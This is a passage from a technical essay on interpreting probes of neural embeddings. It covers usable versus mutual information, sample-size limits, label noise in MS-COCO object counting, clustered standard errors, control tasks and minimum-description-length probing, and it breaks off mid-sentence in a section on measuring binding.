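Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is too easy a standard for an encoder to meet. An encoder that gives each sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with every property as BERT does, but it is not as useful. Likewise, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable text. By this standard, numbering a collection of captions and photographs in order of arrival is as informative as embedding them with CLIP. Reporting that an encoder "contains information" about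 a property therefore tells us almost nothing about the encoder. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded that probing is not meaningful, whereas Hewitt and colleagues conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing".

I(Y;Z) is still the right quantity for some questions, but the objection to using it to compare encoders seems decisive. Pimentel and colleagues largely anticipated this objection. They recommended that researchers study ease of extraction instead, and said that a theory by Xu and colleagues was possibly the only attempt to define it. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which builds on Pimentel and colleagues' framework, adopted the measure from Xu and colleagues' theory.

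### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a set $\mathcal V$ of decoders that the observer may use, such as all linear probes. Each decoder $f$ turns a vector into probabilities for the classes, and can also give probabilities when it receives no vector, written $\varnothing$. Usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is the reduction in the lowest achievable cross-entropy:

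$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$$

The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value that decoders in $\mathcal V$ reach or approach. Xu and colleagues also require that a decoder can always ignore the vector, so receiving it cannot make the best predictions worse, and usable information is never negative. Linear probes meet this condition because setting all the weights $W$ to zero leaves only the constants $b$, which can produce any fixed probabilities. Usable information equals mutual information when all functions are allowed. It cannot exceed mutual information when the family is limited to linear probes or probes with hidden layers, and enlarging the family never reduces it.

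In the two-sign example, the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If a computation replaces $(a,b)$ with $(a,b,ab)$, the mutual information stays at 1 bit, because $a$ and $b$ determine $ab$, but the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information with its topic, but it makes the topic far easier for any realistic reader to predict. They describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, prefer to say that there is no violation, because the computation only makes existing information more usable. The two descriptions agree on the facts, since the inequality concerns mutual information.

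Alain and Bengio's linear probes made far fewer errors at the later layers of ResNet-50 than at the raw input. No layer can add mutual information about what the photograph shows, so the network must have made the information already present easier for a linear classifier to use. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss three apparent paradoxes of information theory, including this one, in which processing makes data more useful without adding information. They give the example of AlphaZero, which learned superhuman play from the rules of its games without any human data. By classical measures it would have learned almost nothing, because a short description is enough to specify its training. They instead propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

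Usable information is measured in bits, so researchers can use it to report results for any property with a probability distribution, including binding (which attribute belongs to which object). Hewitt and colleagues extended it with conditional probing, which measures how much usable information an embedding adds to a baseline.

### What samples can and cannot establish

McAllester and Stratos proved that there is a ceiling on the mutual information anyone can guarantee from samples. They considered every method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound which, whatever the distribution, is correct with probability at least 0.99. With at least 50 samples, any such method will, with probability at least 0.96, report no more than

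$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If a variable has many more than $N^2$ equally likely values, a sample of $N$ will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether the number of values is a modest multiple of $N^2$ or vastly larger, so we cannot use it to guarantee an entropy much above $\ln N^2=2\ln N$. Because mutual information cannot exceed entropy, the same limit applies to any mutual information we can guarantee from the sample.

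For 100,000 samples, the ceiling is 28 nats, or 40 bits. This does not limit ordinary probing, since identifying one of the 31 classes of altered photographs takes less than 5 bits. It matters when estimating the information that whole images and whole texts share. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between CLIP's image and text vectors, equal to the logarithm of the batch size minus the loss. Since the loss cannot be negative, the bound for a batch of 32,768 pairs cannot exceed 15 bits, however much information the vectors share. McAllester and Stratos found the same limit in a test where the true value was 106 nats. With batches of 128, a contrastive estimate stopped at 4.85 nats, which is $\ln 128$. Subtracting one estimated cross-entropy from another gave 104 nats, but such a difference is not guaranteed to be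 either a lower or an upper bound.

Showing that an embedding lacks information about a label requires an upper bound on their mutual information. Suppose someone labels every possible vector 1 or −1 in advance by flipping a coin for each. The vector then determines the label, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If they instead flip a new coin for each example, the mutual information is 0. As long as no vector occurs twice, both procedures produce labels with exactly the same distribution. No probe can tell from such a sample which procedure produced it, and no method can guarantee an upper bound below 1 bit without further assumptions. McAllester and Stratos similarly write that we cannot rule out models far beyond current ones that would dramatically reduce the loss.

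The obstacle does not arise if the vector has only a few possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives two-sided intervals for this case, with a sample size that depends on the number of combinations of value and label. For two labels and 16 possible vectors, about 5,000 samples bring the observed distribution within a distance of 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. If the vector instead consists of 20 binary numbers, the same formula requires about 290 million samples. The method is far from practical for embeddings with hundreds of continuous numbers.

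Usable information avoids this problem because it restricts the decoders. Xu and colleagues prove a two-sided guarantee. If the log-probabilities that the decoders assign always lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$ the estimate from $N$ examples satisfies

$$\big|I_{\mathcal V}-\hat I_{\mathcal V}\big|\ \le\ 4\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit noise in a sample of size $N$. For simple families it typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With enough data, a low estimate therefore shows that the embedding has little information usable by that family. The guarantee assumes that training found the best decoder for the sample, which is realistic for linear probes but not for neural networks in general. Zhang and colleagues note that in practice, when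 the true value is zero, an estimate may fall slightly above or below it, and they treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

### Which notion each claim needs

People who argue that a failed probe does not show missing information are relying on mutual information, because they mean that some decoder outside the chosen family might succeed. Mutual information is also a suitable measure for privacy, because an attacker who obtains stored vectors may use any decoder. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts exactly from the vectors of all the tokens at one layer of a language model, and they argue that storing such vectors amounts to storing the user's text.

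Anyone who treats a failed probe as informative must make the claim about usable information and specify the family of decoders it applies to. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the property is encoded, to be made for reasons independent of the results. Lee and colleagues propose a similar standard for claims that a model represents a property linearly. Such a claim should name the model, the layer, the property, the data, the loss function and the largest loss that still counts as success, so that a probe can refute it.

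*Prompt Reinjection* (2026), a study of transformers that generate images from text, illustrates the distinction. Its probes recovered the words of the prompt less accurately the deeper the layer. The researchers also tried probes with three and five layers and small transformers of up to four blocks, but none recovered much more. They concluded that the prompt had become less recoverable and less usable, but acknowledged that they had not proved a loss of information in the strict sense.

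## Checking the task, the labels and the amount of data

A researcher can test several explanations for a poor probe score without training another classifier, by examining the labels, the test set and the score for each class. NumObjects, the object-counting task of Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, shows why these checks should come first. Scores on it were only slightly above the majority baseline, and much of the reason for the low scores may have little to do with the embeddings.

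### The object-counting results

The task uses MS-COCO, a collection of about 123,000 captioned photographs in which crowd workers outlined objects from 80 categories. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues sorted the photographs into six bins by number of outlined objects. They trained linear probes and probes with one hidden layer of 256 units to predict the bin. Always choosing the lowest bin gives an accuracy of 0.605 on the test set. The best probe, which had a hidden layer, reached 0.683 on the concatenated text and image vectors of HAL, a dual encoder built on the code of VSE++.

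The table gives the accuracy in each bin for this probe, for a linear probe on the same vectors, and for a linear probe on caption vectors from GPT-2, a text-only language model.

| Objects | Training images | Test images | HAL, hidden layer | HAL, linear | GPT-2, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 47,443 | 605 | 0.920 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| 6–11 | 17,580 | 212 | 0.430 | 0.329 | 0.000 |
| 12–17 | 9,626 | 94 | 0.303 | 0.223 | 0.000 |
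| 18–23 | 4,549 | 48 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 24–29 | 2,061 | 26 | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 or more | 1,524 | 15 | 0.520 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Accuracy drops sharply in the rarer bins, but a shortage of training images cannot be the only reason, because the hidden-layer probe did fairly well in the rarest bin, which holds the images with the most objects. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues suggest that a very large number of objects is a property of the whole image, which a caption might express with a word such as "crowd". This bin is also easier to get right because it has a neighbour on only one side.

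A probe can have zero accuracy on a bin even though the vectors hold information about it, as in the earlier example with 90% outdoor photographs. The training set has 23 images with 0–5 objects for every image with 24–29, so a vector could raise the probability of "24–29" from 2.5% to 20% without changing the probe's answer.

Two measures avoid this problem. The first is the average of the accuracies for the six bins, which gives every bin the same weight, so a constant guess scores 0.167. The hidden-layer probe scores 0.410 and the linear probe on HAL 0.250, while the GPT-2 probe is exactly at chance. The second is cross-entropy, with a baseline of 1.67 bits per example (the entropy of the bins in the test set), but the study reports only accuracies.

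### One herd or dozens of sheep

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues blame the weak results partly on the task. There are many valid ways to divide an image into objects, so a photograph of dozens of sheep can also be correctly described as showing one herd. They think the problem lies more in the combination of task and dataset than in counting itself, and suggest using images with an obvious unit to count, such as vehicles in traffic footage.

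MS-COCO's annotation method makes the problem worse. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports that each worker marked at most ten objects of a category per image. After 10 to 15 outlines of the same category, workers painted the rest as a single "crowd" segment. If that segment counts as one object, a photograph of sixty sheep gets a label between 11 and 16, and a probe that correctly predicts sixty will be marked wrong. Objects outside the 80 categories, such as hats and shoes, are not counted. Even expert annotators often disagreed about whether a category was present.

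Before concluding that an embedding lacks information, it is worth having two people label a hundred examples independently. If they choose the same bin only 70% of the time, a probe accuracy near 70% may be about as high as the labels allow.

A probe can help find bad labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) probed a language model for whether sentences were grammatical, using the established CoLA dataset. When they read sentences that the probe called ungrammatical and the dataset called grammatical, most really were ungrammatical. They then had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so the models may have been too strict, but either figure is large enough to lower the score of a perfect probe.

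Counting probes do much better when the unit is clear. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) tested probes on counting pedestrians or traffic barrels. In one model, with the objects 10 metres away, accuracy corrected for chance rose from 67.6% to 87.8% between layers 12 and 16. Barrels were slightly easier, probably because they stand side by side while pedestrians overlap. For *NumerosityVLM* (2026), Fu, Li and colleagues generated 10,800 pictures of separate objects on a white background, divided equally among twelve counts from 1 to 100. Linear probes could read the count from early layers of the image encoders, including CLIP's. These results show that linear probes can recover counts, but they come from other models and simpler pictures, so they do not establish that HAL's vectors hold the count.

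Mixing different kinds of picture can also hurt a linear probe. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examined how the vectors of 46 vision models change between two and three objects in four kinds of picture, including fingers and dots. A linear pattern was detectable in 100% of cases within a single kind of picture, but in only 46.9% across kinds. Scoring a probe separately on each kind of picture, such as street scenes and kitchens, would show whether this is happening.

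### 5,000 pairs from 1,000 images

If $n$ test examples are independent, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.605$ and the 5,000 image-caption pairs of the NumObjects test set, the standard error would be 0.007 if the pairs were independent. But they come from only 1,000 images, each with five captions and one label. A probe whose input is only the image vector makes the same prediction for all five pairs, so it effectively has 1,000 test examples and a standard error of 0.015. When the input includes the caption, the predictions can differ, and the standard error will usually lie between these two values.

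Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for such clusters. Let $s_{i,c}$ be 1 if the answer to example $i$ in cluster $c$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar s$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

For clusters of five whose scores have an average correlation of $\rho$, clustering multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1+4\rho}$, which is 1 for unrelated scores and 2.24 for identical ones. Miller found that clustering increased the standard error by factors of 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 on three tests of language models.

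When two probes are tested on the same $n$ images, the difference $\Delta$ in their accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-\Delta^2)/n}$, where $d$ is the share of images that exactly one probe gets right. The best probe leads the baseline by 0.078, and $d$ cannot exceed 0.712, the sum of their error rates. Even with the cautious figure of $n=1{,}000$, the lead is therefore at least 2.9 standard errors, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

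The gains from merging text and image vectors are less certain. With hidden-layer probes, they were 0.015 for VSE++, 0.012 for the related model VSE-C and 0.009 for HAL. If $d$ is 10%, the standard error is 0.010, and none of these gains reaches the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. The gains with linear probes were larger, and the largest, 0.028, would pass the threshold for any $d$ up to about 20%. Each gain also compares the better of two merging methods with the better of the text and image vectors alone, and choosing the better method on the test set can make the merged embedding look slightly better than it is.

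Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs, but averaging does not reduce the error from having only 1,000 images. They report a variance of at most 0.01. That would allow a standard deviation of up to 0.1 between runs, which is larger than any of the differences discussed here.

The rare bins contain too few images to estimate a probe's accuracy precisely. The top bin has 75 pairs but only 15 images, and getting 8 of 15 right is compatible with a true accuracy from about 30% to 75%. When a probe gets none right, the usual standard-error formula gives zero, although the true accuracy could be as high as 18%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using that formula with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends a Bayesian model for small clustered samples.

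### Scores below the baseline

A linear probe on BERT vectors scored 0.599 and one on GPT-2 vectors scored 0.585, both below the majority baseline of 0.605. These scores are not evidence that the vectors lack the information.

A linear probe can set its weights on the embedding to zero and predict from its constants alone, so it can always match the majority baseline on the training data. If the trained probe does worse than this baseline on its own training data, either the fitting went wrong or minimising cross-entropy led away from the most accurate rule. If it does well in training and falls below the baseline only on new examples, either it has overfitted or the test set is unrepresentative by chance. Comparing training and test accuracy is quick and usually shows which of these two cases applies.

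For BERT, the shortfall of 0.006 is less than one standard error even with $n=5{,}000$, so chance alone could explain it. The probes may also have been undertrained, since they were trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and began to converge only in the last ten.

The GPT-2 probe's overall accuracy is also inconsistent with its accuracies by bin. The accuracies by bin match a probe that always chooses 0–5 objects, which would score 0.605 on this test set, but the reported overall accuracy is 0.585. BERT's accuracies by bin likewise imply an overall score of 0.609 instead of 0.599, and those of the best HAL probe imply 0.695 instead of 0.683. The overall and by-bin figures must come from different runs or different examples, or one set contains an error. It is therefore unclear whether the GPT-2 and BERT probes were below the baseline.

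### What people and other models can do with the raw input

A baseline shows how well one can do without the embedding. An upper reference, which Belinkov calls a skyline, shows how well one can do with everything that went into the embedding, and is just as useful. Belinkov lists three ways to get one, which are measuring human performance, taking the best published result, and training a dedicated model on the original inputs.

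If people and a good dedicated model also score near the baseline, the problem is probably in the task or the labels. If they do well where the probe does badly, the problem is more likely in the embedding, the readout or the probe. A dedicated model's failure is weaker evidence of a problem with the task or labels than people's failure, since the model may just be poor.

The reference score has to come from the same input as the vector under test. NumObjects probes on text vectors scored at most 0.629, but this does not show that the text encoders failed, because the captions may not give the number of objects. A person who read only "a group of white sheep in grassy area next to trees" could not do much better than guess how many sheep there are. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues report no reference score for captions alone, so nobody knows how far 0.629 is from the best possible score.

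Fu and colleagues provide a rough guide to how accurately models count objects in images. They asked seven models to choose the number of objects in unambiguous pictures. The four best averaged 94.9% for one to four objects, 85.6% for 5 to 20 and 52.2% for 20 to 100. A probe on one vector cannot reasonably be expected to be accurate in the upper bins of NumObjects, where the photographs are also cluttered.

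### Whether more data would help

A learning curve shows whether a probe had enough training data. The researcher trains the same probe on, say, a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the data, and scores each version on the same test set. If the score is still rising, the probe family could score higher with more data. If the curve is flat, more data of the same kind will probably not help, although another classifier might. To check whether the curve would have risen for a weak but real signal, the researcher can plant a known signal in the data and repeat the test.

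CLIP usually classifies a photograph by comparing the image vector with the vectors of the class names, which is a linear rule. *Proto-CLIP* (2023) reports that this rule reaches 60.3% accuracy on ImageNet with one of CLIP's smaller encoders, so we know that the image vectors contain information a linear probe could use. Linear probes trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 photographs per class reached 22.1%, 32.0%, 41.3%, 49.6% and 55.9%. The last doubling still added more than six points. A test that stopped at one photograph per class would have found little more than a third of the accuracy that a linear rule can achieve.

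The amount of labelled data a linear probe needs varies greatly between tasks. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled examples per class a probe needs to match CLIP's zero-shot classifier on the same embeddings. The median across their datasets was 5.4, the mean was 20.8 and the highest was 184.

When one class is rare, discarding examples of the common classes to balance the training set can waste information. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on language models to detect spam and dishonest answers. They measured the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for dishonesty) gave an average AUC 0.045 to 0.055 higher than using equal numbers of positives and negatives.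 With 50 to 150 positives, the advantage almost vanished. They weighted the rare class more heavily in the linear probes' loss and scored every probe on a balanced test set.

Belinkov noted in 2021 that hardly anyone had studied how the size of a probing dataset affects the results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a method for comparing two probing set-ups. It starts with a small pilot study to estimate the gap between their accuracies. Half of that gap, written $\varepsilon$, then goes into a standard bound from learning theory, which gives the number of training examples:

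$$n=\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of different classifiers in the probe family and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, which they set to $10^{-8}$. For vectors of 4,096 numbers and $\varepsilon=0.05$, they get about 40,000 examples.

This figure comes from miscounting the possible classifiers. A probe with $D+1$ weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, can take $(2^{32})^{D+1}$ forms, but Zhu and colleagues use $2^{32}\times(D+1)$. With the correct count, the same formula gives a minimum of about 73 million examples, which is useless in practice. Their recommendations are better treated as a rule of thumb.

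Zhu and colleagues' simulations are more informative. They drew many test sets of a given size and counted how often a statistical test detected the difference between two set-ups, aiming for at least 80% of the time. A test set of 256 sentences was enough to distinguish BERT from a deliberately damaged version of itself, where the gap was about 0.13. In a test of verb tense, where the gap between BERT and averaged single-word vectors was roughly 0.03, 1,024 sentences were too few and 4,096 were enough. Even 16,384 sentences were not enough to distinguish a linear probe from one with a hidden layer on a word-order task. They concluded that there was no real difference between these two probes, but failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

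A similar calculation for NumObjects needs only the share $d$ of images that exactly one of two probes gets right. An 80% chance of detecting an accuracy difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level requires about $7.85\,d/\Delta^2$ independent test images. If $d=10\%$, confirming HAL's gain of 0.009 from merging would take about 9,700 images, nearly ten times as many as the test set contains.

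## Choosing the classifier

If the labels and the data are sound, the classifier may still be at fault. A weak probe can miss information that the vector holds. A strong probe is more likely to find it, but may do so by computing the property from other information in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves its input completely, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Most work on choosing probes aims to keep people from reading too much into high scores, and the usual advice is to keep the probe simple. When the score is low, the concern is that the probe missed information, and a simpler probe can make that more likely.

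### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns the labels at random. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, for parts of speech. For each word $v$ in the vocabulary they drew a random tag $C(v)$ from the 45 tags, and every occurrence of that word then got the same tag, so "dog" might always be an adverb. The draw has nothing to do with grammar. A probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag, which works because most words in the test set also occur in the training set. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

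$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly better than the linear probe at the real task, but it is much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang therefore prefer linear probes here, or networks with very small hidden layers. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not make the networks reliably more selective. The preference for linear probes depends on the two kinds of probe being almost equally accurate. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, a bilinear probe (the counterpart of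 a linear one for pairs of words) scored 89.0% and a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function could not extract some of the information about syntax, and that this might sometimes be a reason to choose a network.

Control accuracy is more useful than selectivity for diagnosing a failed probe, because a probe that fails at the real task will usually have low selectivity whatever the cause. Suppose a part-of-speech probe scores 30%. If it also scores 30% on the control task, it cannot recognise words it has already seen, and it is probably too weak or badly trained. If it scores 90% on the control task, it can retrieve thousands of arbitrary facts about words, so a general lack of capacity does not explain the failure. The vector may still encode the property in a form the probe cannot read.

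Controls can also correct a misleading comparison with a baseline. With the 1,000-unit network, ELMo's second layer scored 97.0% and an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 97.1%, but selectivity was 8.8 for the second layer and 1.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely heavily on word identity. Because word identity is harder to read from the second layer, they conclude that this layer must contain other information about parts of speech, even though its accuracy was no higher than the baseline's.

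### Controls for images and captions

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Images raise the same difficulty, because a control task needs items that appear in both the training and the test set. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels of its images and took the resulting low accuracy (22.5% to 25.4% on a spatial task, for example) as support for its probes. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned a random answer letter to each question in a visual test. If no image or question appears in both sets, even a probe that memorises its whole training set will score at chance on such a control, so a low score does not show that the probe cannot memorise.

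*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) solved this problem for language models working through a chain of reasoning. It gave all hidden states at the same position in the chain the same random label, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position. For MS-COCO, one could give each photograph a random label, train on three of its captions and test on the other two. A probe on text or merged vectors would then have to recognise the photograph from a new caption.

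Control accuracy also depends on the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task is unlike language because "love" can never be both a noun and a verb in it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control. This made it look the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether control accuracy is due to the probe alone. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative throughout training for two grammatical properties, but it was higher than the real probe's own score on tasks where the control probe met unseen words. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only their difference.

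Pimentel and colleagues proposed an alternative, the control function, which compares the information in a vector before and after applying a chosen function to it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, showed that the errors of the two approaches differ only in irrelevant terms, so it matters little which one a researcher uses.

### Description length

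Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a trained probe $p$, the message takes

$$L_p=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

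bits, where $x_i$ is a vector and $y_i$ its label. This is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob does not have the probe, so the full cost must include it.

The online code charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far and continue until block $S$:

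$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }s}\log_2\frac{1}{p_{s-1}(y_j\mid x_j)}$$

Here $p_{s-1}$ is the probe after training on the first $s-1$ blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. The variational code charges for the weights directly. Let $\alpha$ be a distribution over weights agreed in advance, $\beta$ the distribution after training and $p_w$ the probe with weights $w$. The length is then the average of the message length $L_{p_w}$ plus a charge for the weights:

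$$L_{\text{var}}=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}\big[L_{p_w}\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)$$

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a network of two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which holds word vectors without context, the network was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the online code was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, compared with about 5,100 without any model. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

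A short code shows that the vectors contain information about the labels, since on average it cannot be shorter than a code that uses only the class frequencies by more than the mutual information. A long code is ambiguous in the same way as a high cross-entropy, and it can also result from slow learning, because the early blocks take many bits to encode even if the probe eventually predicts well. The number of bits per label in the last block helps to separate these cases. If it is well below the entropy of the labels, the probe has extracted some information. If the number of bits per label is still falling from block to block, more data would probably help. If it has stayed at the entropy throughout, this probe family has extracted no information at this sample size.

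### Accuracy against complexity

A single accuracy is one point on a curve that relates accuracy to the complexity of the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, recommend reporting the whole curve. For linear probes they vary a penalty $\lambda$ in the training objective:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\|W\|_*,\qquad \|W\|_*=\sum_j\sigma_j(W)$$

The nuclear norm $\|W\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values $\sigma_j$ of the weight matrix, and penalising it favours probes that use few directions of the vector. The complexity of a neural network probe can be measured by training it on shuffled labels and recording its accuracy on that same training set. This shows how much the probe can memorise, which accuracy on new examples does not.

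Their results show the risk of relying on the simplest probes. BERT did worse on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish than a one-hot encoding, at every level of complexity as measured by the nuclear norm. A one-hot encoding represents each word by a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, so it contains nothing about context. But a word's identity is often enough to guess its part of speech, and no encoding makes identity easier to read. On the harder task of parsing whole English sentences, BERT clearly beat the context-free fastText vectors, scoring 0.57 against 0.40 on a summary of the curve. A low score from a simple probe may therefore reflect the format of the vectors or an easy task on which better vectors have no advantage.

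### The ObjectCategories results

The choice between a weak and a strong probe matters a lot in ObjectCategories, another task from Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues. They selected MS-COCO images that each contain objects from only one of the 80 categories, and the probe had to predict that category. The task had 9,629 training and 1,145 test examples.

| Vectors | Hidden layer of 256 units | Linear |
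|---|---|---|
| BERT, caption | 0.878 | 0.365 |
| GPT-2, caption | 0.811 | 0.137 |
| VSE++, caption | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| HAL, caption | 0.826 | 0.648 |
| HAL, image | 0.799 | 0.730 |
| HAL, concatenated | 0.903 | 0.849 |

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues read the gaps for BERT and GPT-2 as support for Hewitt and Liang's view that a network may simply learn the task when its input is rich enough, and that a linear probe may therefore be more appropriate.

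Even on this reading, the linear scores do not show that the vectors lack information about the category. The network's only input is the vector, and it classified 87.8% of the test examples correctly. BERT's vectors must therefore carry a lot of information about the category, even if they only encode the nouns in the caption and the network learned which category each noun belongs to. The case also differs from Hewitt and Liang's, where the linear probe and the network were equally accurate.

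The rival reading is that something went wrong with the linear probes, possibly because of the scale of the features. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue dimensions", often only one to three, dominate similarity measures in models such as BERT and GPT-2, but are not the dimensions that matter most to the models' behaviour. Such dimensions can also slow a probe's training. If one coordinate varies 100 times as much as the others, plain gradient descent must take steps small enough for that coordinate, and may need on the order of 10,000 times as many steps to fit the rest. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not mention rescaling the features. They did use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, which reduces this problem but does not always remove it. They also used dropout of 0.2, and if it acts on the input, randomly zeroing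 a very large coordinate adds a lot of noise to every class score.

Other details suggest that the probes stopped training too early. The learning rate, or training step size, was 0.0001 for both ObjectCategories and NumObjects. Both ran for 30 passes through the data, but ObjectCategories had about a ninth as many examples, so with the same batch size its probes got about a ninth as many updates. In a third task, detecting altered captions, the learning rate was ten times higher, and the linear probes came much closer to the networks (0.768 against 0.816 for BERT, 0.718 against 0.792 for GPT-2). That task has only two classes, so the comparison is weak evidence at best. The linear probes on BERT and GPT-2 also did suspiciously badly on NumObjects, as noted earlier.

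The third possibility is that the linear probes were well trained, but no linear rule can read the category from these vectors. Unlike BERT and GPT-2, VSE++ learned to match captions to photographs by comparing vectors, which may well have made object categories easy for a linear rule to read.

A few inexpensive experiments would decide between these explanations:

1. Standardise each coordinate and train the linear probe until it converges. If BERT's score rises to about 0.85, scale or fitting caused most of the gap.
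2. If the score stays near 0.365, try a quadratic probe and a hidden layer of ten units. If these small probes succeed, the category is present in a simple nonlinear form.
3. Give each main noun in the captions a random label from the 80, and train the 256-unit network on those. If it does as well as on the real categories, it can learn an arbitrary lookup from nouns, which would support the reading of Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues.

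The study should also report a majority baseline for this task, because GPT-2's 0.137 could be little more than the share of the most common category. I expect the first experiment to close much of the gap, because if a linear probe cannot identify an object from a caption that names it, the probe was probably trained badly, and the result says little about BERT.

### Measuring binding in bits

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares probes of increasing strength on the same vectors. Binding is the information about which features belong to the same object. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as one with a blue square and a red circle, so only binding distinguishes them.

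They describe each scene with two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code $F$ records which colours and shapes occur, and the object code $O$ records which combinations occur, such as "red square". Binding information is the mutual information between the object code and the vector $Z$:

$$B(Z)=I(O;Z)=H(O)-H(O\mid Z)$$

Since the objects determine the features, the binding information beyond what the features explain is

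$$B^*(Z)=I(O;Z\mid F)=I(O;Z)-I(F;Z)$$

Their main dataset, ColorShape, has 8 colours, 8 shapes and therefore 64 possible objects. Each image uses 6 colours and 6 shapes and shows 18 of the 36 possible combinations, at random places and without overlap. The test set draws on 131 selections of colours and shapes that do not occur in training, and each selection allows 8,058,525,440 sets of objects. All are equally likely, so

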